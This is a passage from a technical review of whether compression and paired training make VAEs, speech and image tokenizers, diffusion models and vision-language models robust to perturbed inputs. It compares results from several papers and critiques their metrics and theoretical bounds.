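|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 281 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 328 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 803 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

With one, two or four layers, the output resembled the target more than the original. With eight, it resembled the original slightly more, yet the distance between the clean and attacked posteriors was by far the largest. The attack that damaged the picture least would therefore seem the most damaging to a reader who looked only at the KL column. In these experiments, an anomaly-detection score that NVAE can compute was higher for attacked images than for real ones, so a separate check might have caught the attacks.

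### Do the metrics explain the disagreement?

Camuto and colleagues asked whether models with a larger beta are harder to damage than models with a smaller one, while Kuzina and colleagues mainly asked whether an attack can still succeed. This difference explains much of their apparent disagreement, because a model can be harder to damage and still be attacked successfully. The two groups also agree on the direction of the effect in measurements of the encoder.

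The attack on NVAE shows that a modern hierarchical architecture offers little protection by default, but it does not refute the case for the Seatbelt-VAE. Although NVAE has several layers, it was trained without the total-correlation penalty, and Willetts and colleagues had already found that using up to five layers without the penalty gave no extra robustness.

The results for reconstructions conflict. A larger beta kept the likelihood of the original image high after an attack on MNIST, but it did not stop the output from resembling the target on Fashion-MNIST. The experiments differ in their data, the attacker's goal and the permitted size of the change, so these results alone cannot show which difference matters most. The likelihood score may also overrate heavily compressed models. A blurry picture can match many originals tolerably well, so the original's likelihood may fall only slightly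 when an attack changes the object depicted. Testing the same models with both attacks and both output scores would separate these explanations.

The evidence so far suggests that a larger beta makes an autoencoder less sensitive up to a point, but that an attacker who looks for a specific failure can often still find one.

### Why the geometry of the encoder matters

Khan and Storkey (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, explain the effect of beta through how an encoder stretches the space around each image. The trade-off between reconstruction and the KL penalty leaves regions of the code space with few or no training codes, and training does not determine what the decoder outputs there. An attacker can succeed by pushing an image's code into such a region.

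The encoder does not stretch every direction equally. Suppose that moving an image a distance of 0.1 in one direction moves its code by 1, while the same distance in another direction moves it by 0.05. Random noise spreads its effect over many directions, most of which may be harmless. An attacker can put the whole change into the first. Khan and Storkey find this direction from the matrix:

G = Jmuᵀ Jmu + Jsigmaᵀ Jsigma

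Jmu and Jsigma contain the rates at which the mean and standard deviation change with each pixel. The eigenvector of G with the largest eigenvalue is the direction of greatest stretch. In the example, the two eigenvalues are 100 and 0.25, the squares of the stretching factors 10 and 0.5. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, small steps along the direction of greatest stretch barely changed how the input looked but significantly changed the reconstruction.

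Khan and Storkey report that robustness scores based on the eigenvalues of G correlate with beta. Since a large beta also over-smooths the output, they propose mixup training as an alternative. It blends pairs of training images, encourages the encoder to place the blends in the empty regions between existing codes, and trains the decoder to reconstruct them. This prepares the decoder for regions that the original data left empty, instead of discarding more information. They report that mixup improves robustness with less damage to the reconstructions.

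### Inputs that the training loss never covers

A related objection applies to any value of beta. Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* that the loss is an average over a finite set of training images. It does not directly constrain how the encoder treats images outside that set, even those that differ from a training image by only a few pixels, so minimising the loss perfectly would not remove the problem.

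The demonstration uses a coloured version of MNIST. A consistent model should encode an image, decode the result and repeat the process without changing the digit much. With an ordinary variational autoencoder, the image drifted as the process repeated, because the encoder had not learned to recognise images that its own decoder could produce.

An earlier method from the same group, the smooth encoder, attacks the encoder during training and teaches it to give the clean and attacked images similar codes. The Autoencoding VAE avoids the cost of these attacks by using the decoder to make the second image:

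1. Encode a training image and draw a code z.
2. Decode z to produce a new image.
3. Encode the new image and draw a code z′.
4. Add a term to the loss that rewards z′ for being close to z, and another that keeps the second posterior from becoming too narrow.

A coupling strength, rho, sets how close the codes should be. The reference distribution for z′ has mean rho × z and variance 1 − rho². At rho = 0.975, the value in the main experiments, this distribution's standard deviation is about 0.22. The added terms treat the decoder as fixed, so they directly train only the encoder.

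Cemgil and colleagues tested the encoders by freezing them, training a linear classifier on mu and attacking it with PGD. The table gives accuracy on the digits of coloured MNIST. Column headings show the most each pixel could change, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones; lower is better.

| Training method | Clean | Limit 0.1 | Limit 0.2 | Relative training time | FID |
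|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 93.8% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 1 | 12.44 |
| Smooth encoder, trained at 0.1 | 94.3% | 89.6% | 1.8% | 4 | 13.01 |
| Smooth encoder, trained at 0.2 | 95.7% | 92.6% | 87.3% | 4 | 11.72 |
| Autoencoding VAE | 97.3% | 88.1% | 54.8% | 1.5 | 15.46 |
| Ordinary autoencoder, retrained on its own samples | 94.1% | 72.8% | 20.8% | 1.5 | 12.44 |

The smooth encoder protected well against attacks up to the size used in its training, but the version trained at 0.1 failed almost completely against attacks of size 0.2. The Autoencoding VAE's accuracy fell more gradually, although its training included no attacks. Its images were worse as measured by FID. The method in the last row gave less protection, but developers could use it to repair an existing model without changing the decoder or needing the original training data.

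These gains are much larger than the one or two points that compression added to adversarially trained classifiers, but they come from an easy dataset, and stronger attacks might reduce them. The classifier read mu without noise, so random sampling did not mislead the attacker. The scores measure only whether a classifier can still use the codes, so they don't show whether the decoder still draws the right picture.

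The CelebA results are more mixed. Under attacks with a limit of 0.1, the Autoencoding VAE's accuracy fell from 97.9% to 85.2% for baldness and from 96.1% to 91.5% for mustaches, but from 77.7% to 3.6% for smiling and from 81.0% to 7.3% for lipstick. Few people in CelebA are bald or have a mustache, so a classifier that always predicted "no" would score over 90% on both, with or without an attack. Always predicting "no" doesn't work for smiling and lipstick, which are more common, and the method gave almost no protection on those attributes. An ordinary autoencoder scored about zero under attack, so the method had some effect, but the high scores on rare attributes make it look more useful than it was.

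### Pulling an image and its altered copy together

In *Consistency Regularization for Variational Auto-Encoders* (Sinha and Dieng, 2021), the second view is an ordinary transformed copy of the image. The transformations shifted an image by up to 2 pixels, rotated it by up to 15 degrees or resized it by up to 10%. With lambda now standing for the weight on the alignment term, the loss is:

loss = autoencoder loss on the image + autoencoder loss on the copy + lambda × KL(copy's posterior ‖ image's posterior)

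This is explicit alignment inside a generative model. When transformed copies were added to the training data without the last term, the encoder still placed an image and its copy in different parts of the code space.

The table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the codes of CIFAR-10 images.

| Base model | No copies | Copies added to the data | Copies and KL term |
|---|---|---|---|
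| Ordinary autoencoder | 32.6% | 40.1% | 44.7% |
| beta-VAE, beta = 10 | 36.5% | 42.1% | 46.1% |
| NVAE | 57.9% | 66.4% | 71.4% |

Most of the gain came from adding the copies, and the KL term contributed another four to five points. Comparing the first two rows also suggests some benefit from compression, but less than from the pairs.

The model became more consistent without keeping less information overall. On MNIST, the estimated mutual information between images and codes rose slightly, from 124.5 for the ordinary model to 126.3 with the full method, while the negative log-likelihood improved from 83.7 to 81.2. With beta = 10 and no copies, the information fell to 6.3 and the negative log-likelihood worsened to 126.1. Training on pairs can therefore make a model insensitive to known changes with much less loss of image quality than general compression.

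The weight on the KL term still matters. With lambda = 1 instead of 0.1, the model's likelihood was slightly worse than the ordinary autoencoder's. The KL term conflicts with reconstruction because it encourages the encoder to ignore shifts, while the decoder needs the code to record the shift so that it can rebuild a shifted copy in its shifted position.

Sinha and Dieng showed that paired training makes codes more consistent and useful under mild transformations. They did not attack their models or test them on blur or noise, so their results do not show that paired training makes an autoencoder hard to mislead.

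### What a guarantee costs

A better attack could defeat all the protection described so far. In *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2022) instead limit how much the networks' outputs can change when their inputs change. If a function has a Lipschitz constant of 5, an input change of length 1 changes the output by at most 5. Their method enforces this limit in every layer of the encoder and decoder, so the developer can choose the level of robustness before training.

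Let a be the decoder's constant, b the constant for the encoder's mean, and s the length of a fixed vector of standard deviations, one for each dimension of the code. The reconstruction stays within a distance r of a clean reconstruction with a probability above q for every perturbation shorter than:

√[(1 − q) × (r/a)² − 4s²] / b

Barrett and colleagues tested r = 8 and q = 0.5 on MNIST. With s = 0.1, the formula gives a length of about 0.22 when both constants are 5, and 0.05 when both are 10. If the expression under the root is negative, the formula gives no guarantee.

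These guarantees are weak. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so changing each by 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1 gives a perturbation of length 0.22. The permitted change in the output, 8, is equivalent to changing every pixel by about 0.29. The guarantee therefore only rules out tiny perturbations being severely amplified, and it is only certain to hold for more than half of the draws. In experiments, the estimated margins were larger than the guaranteed ones, often much larger, as is common with this kind of proof.

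Image quality limits how far a developer can lower the constants. Barrett and colleagues found that constants between about 5 and 10 were useful. Below that range, the reconstructions were too poor, and above it, the models were no more robust than ordinary ones. Within the range, more robust models had lower reconstruction likelihoods.

In the earlier bound of Camuto and colleagues, more noise (a larger sigma) could widen the margin. In this formula it always narrows the guarantee, because the formula compares two noisy draws, which differ even when the input does not change. When Barrett and colleagues varied the noise in their constrained models, it had little effect compared with the Lipschitz constants. Noise may help mainly by forcing an unconstrained network to become smooth during training, so it adds less when the architecture already enforces smoothness. If so, a large beta protects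 an autoencoder mostly through this smoothing effect, not because the code contains fewer bits.

### A bottleneck in an invertible network

A normalising flow is a generative model made of reversible steps. It turns an image into a code of the same size and can recover the image exactly from that code, which lets it compute the image's likelihood. Such a network seems incompatible with a bottleneck because a reversible function discards no information.

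In *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*, Ardizzone and colleagues (2020) add a small amount of noise to the input before it enters the network. This makes I(Z;X) finite. For example, it is about 4.6 nats for a single Gaussian value with variance 1 and noise with standard deviation 0.01. The network's weights still cannot change I(Z;X), because every reversible step preserves it. Training can reduce the other part of the variational penalty, the divergence between the actual distribution of codes and a reference distribution. The reference has a separate cluster for each class, so the prediction term can reward codes that fall in the right cluster.

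Beta sets the balance between modelling the images and classifying them. Ardizzone and colleagues found that models trained with intermediate settings were nearly as accurate as ordinary classifiers, estimated their own uncertainty better, and could detect unfamiliar inputs. These gains do not show that a clean image and its damaged copy receive the same code. In a reversible network, two different inputs to the reversible steps always have different codes, so any robustness has to come from where the codes lie and how the classifier uses them.

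## What do limited codes do for image and speech generators?

The autoencoders in the previous section rebuild their own input. Many current image and speech generators use a similar design as a first stage and add a second model that learns to generate the codes. Developers build such a system in five steps:

1. They train a tokenizer. Its encoder turns an image or recording into a series of features, and its quantizer replaces each feature with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook.
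2. They train a decoder to turn the codes back into an image or sound, either together with the encoder or afterwards.
3. They freeze the tokenizer and convert the training data into codes.
4. They train the second model, often a language model, to predict each code from the ones before it.
5. To generate something new, the second model produces a series of codes and the decoder turns it into an image or sound.

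Some image generators have no codebook. Their encoder passes on continuous features, which the second model learns to generate.

A codebook sets a hard limit on how much information passes through it. A speech tokenizer that produces 25 codes a second from a list of 8,192 passes on at most 325 bits a second, while an uncompressed recording with 16,000 samples a second at 16 bits each takes 256,000. This leaves little room for background noise, but a clean recording and a slightly noisy copy can still get different codes, because the limit fixes the number of codes and not the boundaries between them. Quantization removes small differences in the middle of a code's range but magnifies them at the edge. For example, if a feature is a single number and the two available codes stand for 0 and 1, moving the feature from 0.1 to 0.2 leaves the code unchanged, while moving it from 0.49 to 0.51 changes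 the code from 0 to 1.

A changed code harms the second model, a language model, because it starts out treating codes as arbitrary labels. A wrong code is like a wrong word in a sentence, even if it is next to the correct code in the codebook. Inconsistent codes also make training harder, because the model has to learn many code sequences for the same spoken words.

Studies of tokenizers make three kinds of claim: that a tokenizer leads to better samples, that its codes change less when the input is perturbed, and that the whole system produces good output from damaged input. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others. For example, better samples in an experiment with no damaged inputs don't show that the system produces good output from damaged ones.

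### How often speech codes change

In *Augmentation Invariant Discrete Representation for Generative Spoken Language Modeling*, Gat, Kreuk and colleagues (2022) measured steadiness with the unit edit distance. This is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one series of codes into another, relative to its length. They first merged repeated codes, so that 11 11 11 21 becomes 11 21 and slower speech does not automatically count as a change.

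One study used HuBERT, a model that learns speech features from unlabelled recordings, and made its codebook with k-means, a standard method that groups similar features into clusters. It then altered each recording without changing the words, by changing the speed by up to 20%, shifting the pitch by up to four semitones, simulating room echo or adding background noise.

To make the codes steadier, a small trained network replaces k-means while HuBERT stays frozen. The network learns to produce, from an altered recording, the codes that k-means gave the clean one. Because stretching speech changes the number of features, the loss adds up the probabilities of every way of aligning the features with the target codes. In a second version, the trained network supplies the target codes for another network, and the process repeats. The table gives edit distances as percentages, with the repeated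 version in the last two rows.

| Quantizer | Speed | Pitch | Echo | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means, 50 codes | 39.6 | 44.3 | 28.3 | 29.7 |
| k-means, 500 codes | 50.6 | 58.9 | 39.7 | 36.5 |
| Trained on pairs, 50 codes | 26.9 | 30.2 | 19.9 | 24.7 |
| Trained on pairs, 500 codes | 36.5 | 40.8 | 25.8 | 27.5 |

The first two rows come close to a direct test of capacity. Reducing the codebook from 500 entries to 50 lowers the limit from about 9.0 to 5.6 bits per code, and the codes became steadier. Explicit alignment through training on pairs helped more than this tenfold cut, since the trained quantizer with 500 codes was steadier than k-means with 50 under all four alterations.

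A quantizer that assigned everything to one code would get a perfect edit distance, so Gat and colleagues also tested whether the codes still distinguished similar speech sounds. With 500 codes, the error rate on this test fell from 5.98% to 4.96% for clean recordings from a single speaker, so the steadier codes still distinguished the sounds. When they trained HuBERT as well as the quantizer, the edit distance improved further but the codes distinguished sounds less well.

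### Voting on each bit

*StableToken* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies newer tokenizers, which are trained inside a speech recognition system. The paper points out that the recognition loss depends only on the final transcript, so it does not reward the encoder for giving clean and noisy speech the same codes.

The StableToken tokenizer has five parallel branches that read the same features. Each branch produces 13 numbers and keeps only their signs, giving a 13-bit code. The final code takes the majority value of each bit. In one example, noise caused three of the five branches to produce a wrong code. Two of them had flipped one bit and the third had flipped another, so the vote on each bit still recovered the right code. A vote on whole codes would not have produced a majority.

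If every bit in every branch flipped independently with probability 0.1, a single branch would get all 13 bits right 25% of the time, and the vote would do so 89% of the time. The real gain is smaller because all the branches read the same noisy features, so they tend to make the same errors.

During training, a random minority of the branches receives features from a noisy copy of the recording, and the rest receive features from the clean version. A consensus loss penalises the distance between each branch's 13 numbers and the average across all five branches. This explicit alignment acts on the numbers before rounding, where the gradient is smoother.

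The table gives unit edit distances as percentages. "Unfamiliar noise" means kinds of real background noise absent from StableToken's training. The last column averages six conditions.

| Tokenizer | Codebook size | Codes per second | Artificial (Gaussian) noise | Unfamiliar noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Spin | 2,048 | 50 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| S3 Tokenizer | 4,096 | 25 | 35.4 | 24.6 | 26.2 |
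| CosyVoice2 | 6,561 | 25 | 54.7 | 32.1 | 38.7 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 16,384 | 12.5 | 42.4 | 28.6 | 31.1 |
| StableToken | 8,192 | 25 | 12.9 | 11.0 | 10.2 |

CosyVoice2 and StableToken have almost the same capacity, but noise changed CosyVoice2's codes nearly four times as much. Capacity mattered more in SpeechTokenizer, which describes each moment of audio with several codes, the later ones adding acoustic detail. The average distance between its codes for clean and noisy audio was 26.7% with one code per moment, 45.4% with three and 62.1% with eight.

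These tokenizers also differ in their training data, so the best evidence about the method comes from removing its parts one after another. Under Gaussian noise, the edit distance rose from 12.9% to 24.8% without the consensus loss, to 30.8% when Song and colleagues also stopped giving some branches noisy copies, and to 34.5% when they also reduced the five branches to one. The consensus loss therefore made the largest difference, though the effects might differ if the parts were removed in another order. The loss did not appear to reduce accuracy on clean speech, where the word error rate was 2.03% with and without it.

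### What steadier codes do for the speech model

Song and colleagues tested the whole system by fine-tuning the same language model, Qwen2.5-3B, with each tokenizer. On clean speech, the systems recognised words about equally well. When unfamiliar noise was as strong as the speech, the word error rate was 20.34% with StableToken and 29.94% with the baseline. On the real recordings in CHiME-4, a benchmark of noisy speech, the rate was 35.90% with StableToken and 51.08% with GLM-4-Voice, the next best. Emotion recognition also declined more slowly with StableToken as noise increased. These results are evidence of robustness to damaged inputs, but the systems produced transcripts and emotion labels rather than speech.

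When the same language model generated speech from text, the input was undamaged, so the gains were in sample quality. A speech recogniser made errors on 4.43% of the words in the English output with StableToken, compared with 6.19% with GLM-4-Voice. In Chinese the rates were 3.02% and 5.26%. Naturalness scores were slightly lower in English (4.12 versus 4.19) and higher in Chinese (4.08 versus 3.85). Song and colleagues attribute the clearer speech to codes that are easier to learn. That is plausible, but StableToken also reconstructed speech a little more intelligibly than the other tokenizers, so its codes may simply preserve the words better.

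The earlier study found smaller benefits. With 500 codes, a language model's accuracy at telling real words from invented ones, such as "brick" from "blick", rose from 66.9% to 69.3% (guessing would give 50%). In Spanish-to-English speech translation, the BLEU quality score rose from 13.1 to 15.9. The new translation system also used the ordinary HuBERT instead of a multilingual version, so the steadier codes may not account for the whole gain. Neither test used artificially damaged recordings.

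The choice of pairs again determines what the codes leave out. Gat and colleagues treat pitch and duration as irrelevant to the spoken content, which suits a system that only needs to recover words. A translator that must also preserve the speaker's voice would have to get some of that information elsewhere.

### Image codes and the second model's errors

Researchers usually perturb image codes to address errors that arise during generation. During training, the second model predicts each code from the correct preceding codes. When it generates an image, it relies on its own earlier predictions, so one unlikely code can lead to more. The decoder then receives combinations of codes that it never saw in training. If the user supplies only a class label or a text prompt, the encoder does not run, so its response to a blurred photograph is irrelevant.

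In *Robust Latent Matters*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) imitate these errors while training a tokenizer called RobustTok. They replace every code in a tenth of the training images with a random choice from its 100 nearest neighbours in the codebook, and halve the strength of this perturbation as training proceeds. The decoder still has to rebuild the original image.

Tokenizers can also be tested without training a second model. The proposed test replaces 50% to 90% of an image's codes with near neighbours, decodes the result and calculates the FID. This perturbed FID predicted the quality of generated images among tokenizers with codebooks of the same size, while the ordinary reconstruction FID did not predict it among the 11 existing tokenizers tested.

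The table gives the FIDs from one of their comparisons, which used a codebook of 4,096 entries and the generator LlamaGen-L. Lower FIDs are better.

| Share of training images perturbed | Reconstruction | Perturbed codes | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 6.98 | 7.91 |
| 10% | 1.58 | 3.61 | 4.60 |
| 50% | 3.97 | 4.52 | 9.31 |

A little perturbation made reconstructions slightly worse and generated images much better. Too much made both worse, yet the perturbed FID was still better than with no perturbation, so this new test is not a perfect predictor either. The benefit shrank when the generator used guidance, a standard technique that moves samples closer to the requested class. With guidance, the FID was 4.13 without perturbation and 3.93 with 10% perturbation.

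A smaller codebook helped too. Before Qiu and colleagues added any perturbation, reducing the codebook from 8,192 to 4,096 entries improved the FID of generated images from 14.64 to 7.91 without guidance and from 4.48 to 4.13 with it. They suggest that simpler codes are easier for the second model to learn. However, in IBQ, another family of tokenizers, the version with 1,024 codes produced worse images than the one with 8,192, so a smaller codebook doesn't always help.

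*Image Tokenizer Needs Post-Training* (2025) adds a stage to the method after the second model is trained. The developer fine-tunes the decoder to fit that model, so the decoder no longer relies only on imitated errors.

### Noise in continuous features

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Denoising Makes Good Tokenizers*, apply a similar idea mainly to continuous features. They blend each feature with random noise during training and require the decoder to produce the clean image:

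noisy feature = (1 − tau) × feature + tau × gamma × noise

Tau is a random number between 0 and 1, and gamma, which sets the strength of the noise, worked best at about 3. Adding noise to the signal worked less well than blending the two, probably because the original signal can remain dominant. An encoder could keep it dominant by making its features very large, which the Gaussian penalty discourages in a variational bottleneck. Blending makes this harder because the signal shrinks as the noise grows.

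The loss includes that Gaussian penalty, but with a weight of only 0.000001, so the method provides little evidence about the effect of the usual compression term. Noise in the features also limits how much fine detail can reach the decoder, but it is used only during training.

All six generators in the main comparison performed better with the new tokenizer than with the best standard one. The FID of MAR, which predicts features in stages, fell from 3.71 to 2.43. The FID of SiT, which removes noise from a whole image's features at once, fell from 6.26 to 5.13. As with RobustTok, samples improved even though reconstruction was less exact, with a slightly worse reconstruction FID of 0.68 compared with 0.53.

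Yang and colleagues also tried tokenizers that encode each image as a fixed number of feature vectors. With 128 vectors, noise during training improved MAR's FID from 3.92 to 3.14. With only 32, noise did not improve FID when the generators used guidance (5.22 without noise and 5.51 with it), possibly because so few vectors already leave out much of the fragile detail that noise would remove.

The main experiments in both image studies score generated samples. The results support the claim that the samples are better and, for RobustTok, show that the decoder tolerates altered codes. The experiments do not test whether a clean photograph and a damaged copy receive the same codes.

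### Adversarial training in diffusion models

A diffusion model has the same mismatch between training and use. It learns to denoise real images with a known amount of noise added, but during generation each step starts from the imperfect result of the previous one. *Improved Diffusion-Based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adding adversarial perturbations to the noisy images during training.

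Let a be the share of the original image's variance that remains at a given step. The noisy image is √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise. Adding a small perturbation d gives:

√a × image + √(1 − a) × [noise + d / √(1 − a)]

The network normally predicts the noise. Here it has to predict the whole expression in square brackets, which leads back to the same clean image. At each training step, the program searches for a small d that makes this prediction as inaccurate as possible.

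The gains were often largest when the model generated images in few steps, since each step then leaves more error. On small ImageNet pictures, with five steps of a fast sampling method, the FID improved from 27.72 to 17.36. With 50 steps of an older method, it improved from 5.30 to 4.01, but adding random noise during training did slightly better, at 3.83. The "robustness" in the title means tolerance of the model's own errors. The reported scores measure sample quality and how well images match their prompts, not performance on damaged prompts or reference images.

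### Compression when a diffusion model cleans an image

In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) studied systems that pass an attacked image through a diffusion model before classifying it. The model usually adds some noise to the image and then removes it, which is supposed to remove the attack as well.

Liu and Wei found that running an attacked image through a diffusion model moves it further from the clean image, contrary to the usual explanation that it brings the image closer. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from the clean image grew from 1.08 to 3.64, mostly because of the random noise that the diffusion model uses. When they fixed that noise, inputs scattered around a clean image at a distance of about 1.00 ended up only 0.24 from their common centre.

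The compression rate is the distance after cleaning divided by the distance before it, so a lower rate means stronger compression. The estimates use random perturbations and don't require running an attack. The table compares the rate with accuracy under PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 for three ways of running the diffusion model.

| Method | Noise level (steps) | Compression rate | Accuracy under attack |
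|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 10 | 0.552 | 0.1% |
| Reverse-only | 50 | 0.248 | 18.5% |
| DDIM | 150 | 0.241 | 15.6% |
| DDPM | 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% |
| DDPM | 150 | 0.201 | 35.3% |
| Reverse-only | 100 | 0.195 | 34.9% |
| Reverse-only | 150 | 0.177 | 43.0% |

Different methods with similar compression rates had similar accuracy, and the results lay close to a single S-shaped curve. The proposed explanation is that if cleaning shrinks the region an attacker can reach, less of that region crosses a boundary between classes.

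"Compression" here means that distances shrink, which does not by itself lower the mutual information. The measure is closer to the sensitivity penalty that Pensia and colleagues proposed. But the shrinking is selective, as a bottleneck's compression is meant to be. According to Liu and Wei's analysis, the diffusion model mostly suppresses changes that make an image look unnatural and preserves changes that lead to another plausible image.

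The accuracies in the table assume an attacker who knows the exact random noise that the diffusion model will use. For DDPM at 100 steps, accuracy was 71.9% when the noise differed between attack and test, 59.3% when the attacker averaged gradients over many draws, and 23.7% when the noise was the same. Liu and Wei conclude that most of the apparent protection is gradient obfuscation. A real attacker may not be able to predict the noise, so the 23.7% figure reflects a stronger attack than some systems will face. However, Liu and Wei expect attacks that average over more draws to succeed more often.

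Wang and colleagues add adversarial perturbations to the usual diffusion loss, and Liu and Wei measure compression in diffusion models that were not trained to compress. Neither study trains with a bottleneck objective, so they don't show whether a bottleneck would make a diffusion model's output steadier.

A tester should use the same random noise for the clean and perturbed runs, since cleaning a single input with different noise produced outputs 3.28 from their centre, compared with 0.24 for slightly different inputs cleaned with the same noise.

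## Does it make vision-language models steadier?

The tokenizer and diffusion studies used little or no compression penalty. In *Visual Instruction Bottleneck Tuning*, Oh, Li and colleagues (2025) applied a variational bottleneck loss to a large generator. Their method, Vittle, trains a vision-language model to answer questions about images. They tested whether the answers stayed good when the image was blurred or noisy, or when the question contained errors.

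Their main model was LLaVA-v1.5-7B. Its image encoder turns a picture into a series of features, and a small network called the projector converts these into the format of word embeddings. A language model with 32 layers, or blocks, then processes them with the question and generates the answer. The first training stage updates only the projector, using captioned images. The second, called instruction tuning, updates the projector and language model together, using questions and instructions with answers. The image encoder stays frozen in both stages. Vittle changes only the second stage.

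### Where the bottleneck goes

Vittle adds a noisy layer after block 24 of the language model:

1. A small network reads the features of each image token and outputs a mean and a variance for every dimension. A second network does the same for the text tokens.
2. The program draws sampled features from these Gaussian posteriors with the reparameterisation trick.
3. It averages the sampled features with the original ones.
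4. The last eight blocks read the average and predict the answer.

The image tokens come first, and each token can use only the tokens before it. The image posteriors therefore depend on the image alone, while the text posteriors depend on both the image and the question. This lets the penalty split into two parts:

loss = cross-entropy of the answer + beta × [KL(image posterior ‖ image prior) + KL(text posterior ‖ text prior)]

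Oh and colleagues trained one version with a fixed standard Gaussian prior and another with a learned prior, whose mean and variance are the same for every example.

They set beta to 0.1/d, where d is the number of dimensions in each token's features. This is the same as averaging the penalty over the dimensions and multiplying by 0.1. With this model's 4,096 dimensions, a token whose posteriors all had mu = 1 and sigma = 0.5 would have a total penalty of about 3,350 nats but add only 0.08 to the loss. Such a small weight leaves room for far more information than a typical answer needs.

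Oh and colleagues tried placing the bottleneck layer in blocks 8, 16, 20, 24, 28 and 31, but training did not converge when it was in the early blocks. Of the three later positions, block 24 gave the best results for detecting invented objects and block 28 for answering open-ended questions.

### Information that avoids the penalty

The penalty covers the sampled features, but the later blocks read something else:

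input to the later blocks = ½ × original features + ½ × sampled features

The KL penalty does not bound how much information reaches the later blocks, because it does not limit the size of the original features. Even if the penalty falls to zero, so that the sampled features are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, the later blocks still receive half of each original feature, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. If an original feature is −10 for one image and +10 for another, it contributes −5 or +5, and the noise almost never hides the difference.

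Oh and colleagues tried relying more on the sampled features, whose share of the average normally rises from 0 to 0.5 during training. When the final share was 0.75 or 1, the language-modelling loss did not converge, and they suggest that a model can hardly write a valid answer from the compressed features alone. A final share of 1 matches the design that the theory describes, in which everything passes through the penalised features.

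On altered questions, a share of 0.1 worked about as well as a share of 0.5, with average scores of 73.1 and 73.0, compared with 72.3 without Vittle. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the added noise or the extra layers. Oh and colleagues compared values of beta from 0.01/d to 1/d, but not beta = 0, which would separate these causes from compression.

### The effective-mutual-information bound

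Oh and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect robustness. They use a measure from their earlier work called effective mutual information:

effective mutual information = I(X; model's answer) − I(X; reference answer)

The first term measures how strongly the model's answers depend on the queries. The second adjusts for how strongly good answers depend on the queries in the same dataset. The effective mutual information difference (EMID) is the effective mutual information on clean data minus its value on perturbed data. A higher EMID is meant to indicate a larger loss of quality.

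The bound on EMID uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, JS, which is the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. Here the two distributions are those of clean and perturbed data:

EMID ≤ H_max × [√JS(image features) + √JS(text features) + √Delta] + entropy gap on clean data + entropy gap on perturbed data

H_max is the maximum, over all inputs, of the uncertainty about the correct answer plus the entropy of the model's answers. Delta measures how much the clean and perturbed inputs still differ once the features are known. Each entropy gap is the difference in entropy between the model's answers and the reference answers.

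The proof assumes that a perturbation leaves the correct answer to each input unchanged, which may be false if it deletes an important word. It also assumes that the distribution of image features given text features, and of text features given image features, is the same for clean and perturbed data. If every combination of image and text features has some chance of occurring, these two conditional distributions determine the joint distribution, so clean and perturbed features would have exactly the same distribution and there would be no shift to explain.

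Oh and colleagues drop Delta when they interpret the bound, on the grounds that the answer depends on the input only through the features. They argue that Vittle reduces the remaining terms because the priors draw the feature distributions together and the prediction loss lowers the entropy of the answers. However, their proof contains this identity:

2 × JS(inputs) = 2 × JS(features) + Delta

The test data fix the left-hand side, so anything that brings the features closer raises Delta by the same amount. Suppose the left-hand side is 0.5, the feature term is 0.4 and Delta is 0.1. The square roots of the last two add up to 0.95. If training reduces the feature term to 0.1, Delta rises to 0.4, and the sum is still 0.95. The sum is never less than √0.5, or 0.71, which is the value in the proof before the features appear. The bound therefore does not show that closer features make a model more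 robust. The inequality based on the KL divergence between posteriors makes that connection directly, but it requires all the information to pass through the noisy features.

### Results on damaged images and altered questions

The evaluation covers 45 datasets, but 28 of them are versions of LB-COCO, a set of only 90 image-question pairs. One version is clean and 27 are perturbed:

- Nine damage the image with blur, noise, fog, frost or changes in brightness and contrast.
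- Nine alter the question by changing characters or words, or by translating it into Arabic, Greek or Hindi.
- Nine combine zoom blur, frost or Gaussian noise with one of the three translations.

GPT-4o graded each answer and a reference answer. The score is the ratio of the two grades, as a percentage, averaged over three runs of the grader.

| Training method | Clean | Image perturbed | Question perturbed | Both perturbed |
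|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.8 | 73.4 | 72.2 | 62.3 |
| Vittle, learned prior | 76.7 | 73.9 | 73.0 | 62.7 |
| Vittle, fixed prior | 76.1 | 74.2 | 74.1 | 64.4 |

With the fixed prior, Vittle scored 0.8 to 2.1 points higher than the standard model on perturbed inputs and 1.7 points lower on clean ones. Damaging the image lowered the standard model's score by 4.4 points and Vittle's by 1.9, but 1.7 points of that 2.5-point difference came from Vittle's lower clean score, which makes it look steadier than it is. In a separate test with three levels of severity, Vittle's advantage was generally larger under severe perturbations.

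The largest gain was on inputs with both parts perturbed. All of these include a translation, so the column partly measures how well the model answers questions in Arabic, Greek and Hindi. The three runs of the grader also don't show how much scores would vary if the model were retrained. With only 90 pairs, differences of less than a point are weak evidence.

POPE tests whether a model claims to see objects that aren't there, using 9,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Standard training scored 86.98% on clean images and 84.12% on average across nine kinds of image damage. Vittle with the fixed prior scored 87.81% and 84.99%. Both models' scores fell by about 2.8 points on damaged images, so Vittle made the model slightly more accurate on this test but no more robust.

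None of these scores measures consistency directly, but in an example from Oh and colleagues, Vittle gave exactly the same response after the image was damaged, while the standard model's response changed.

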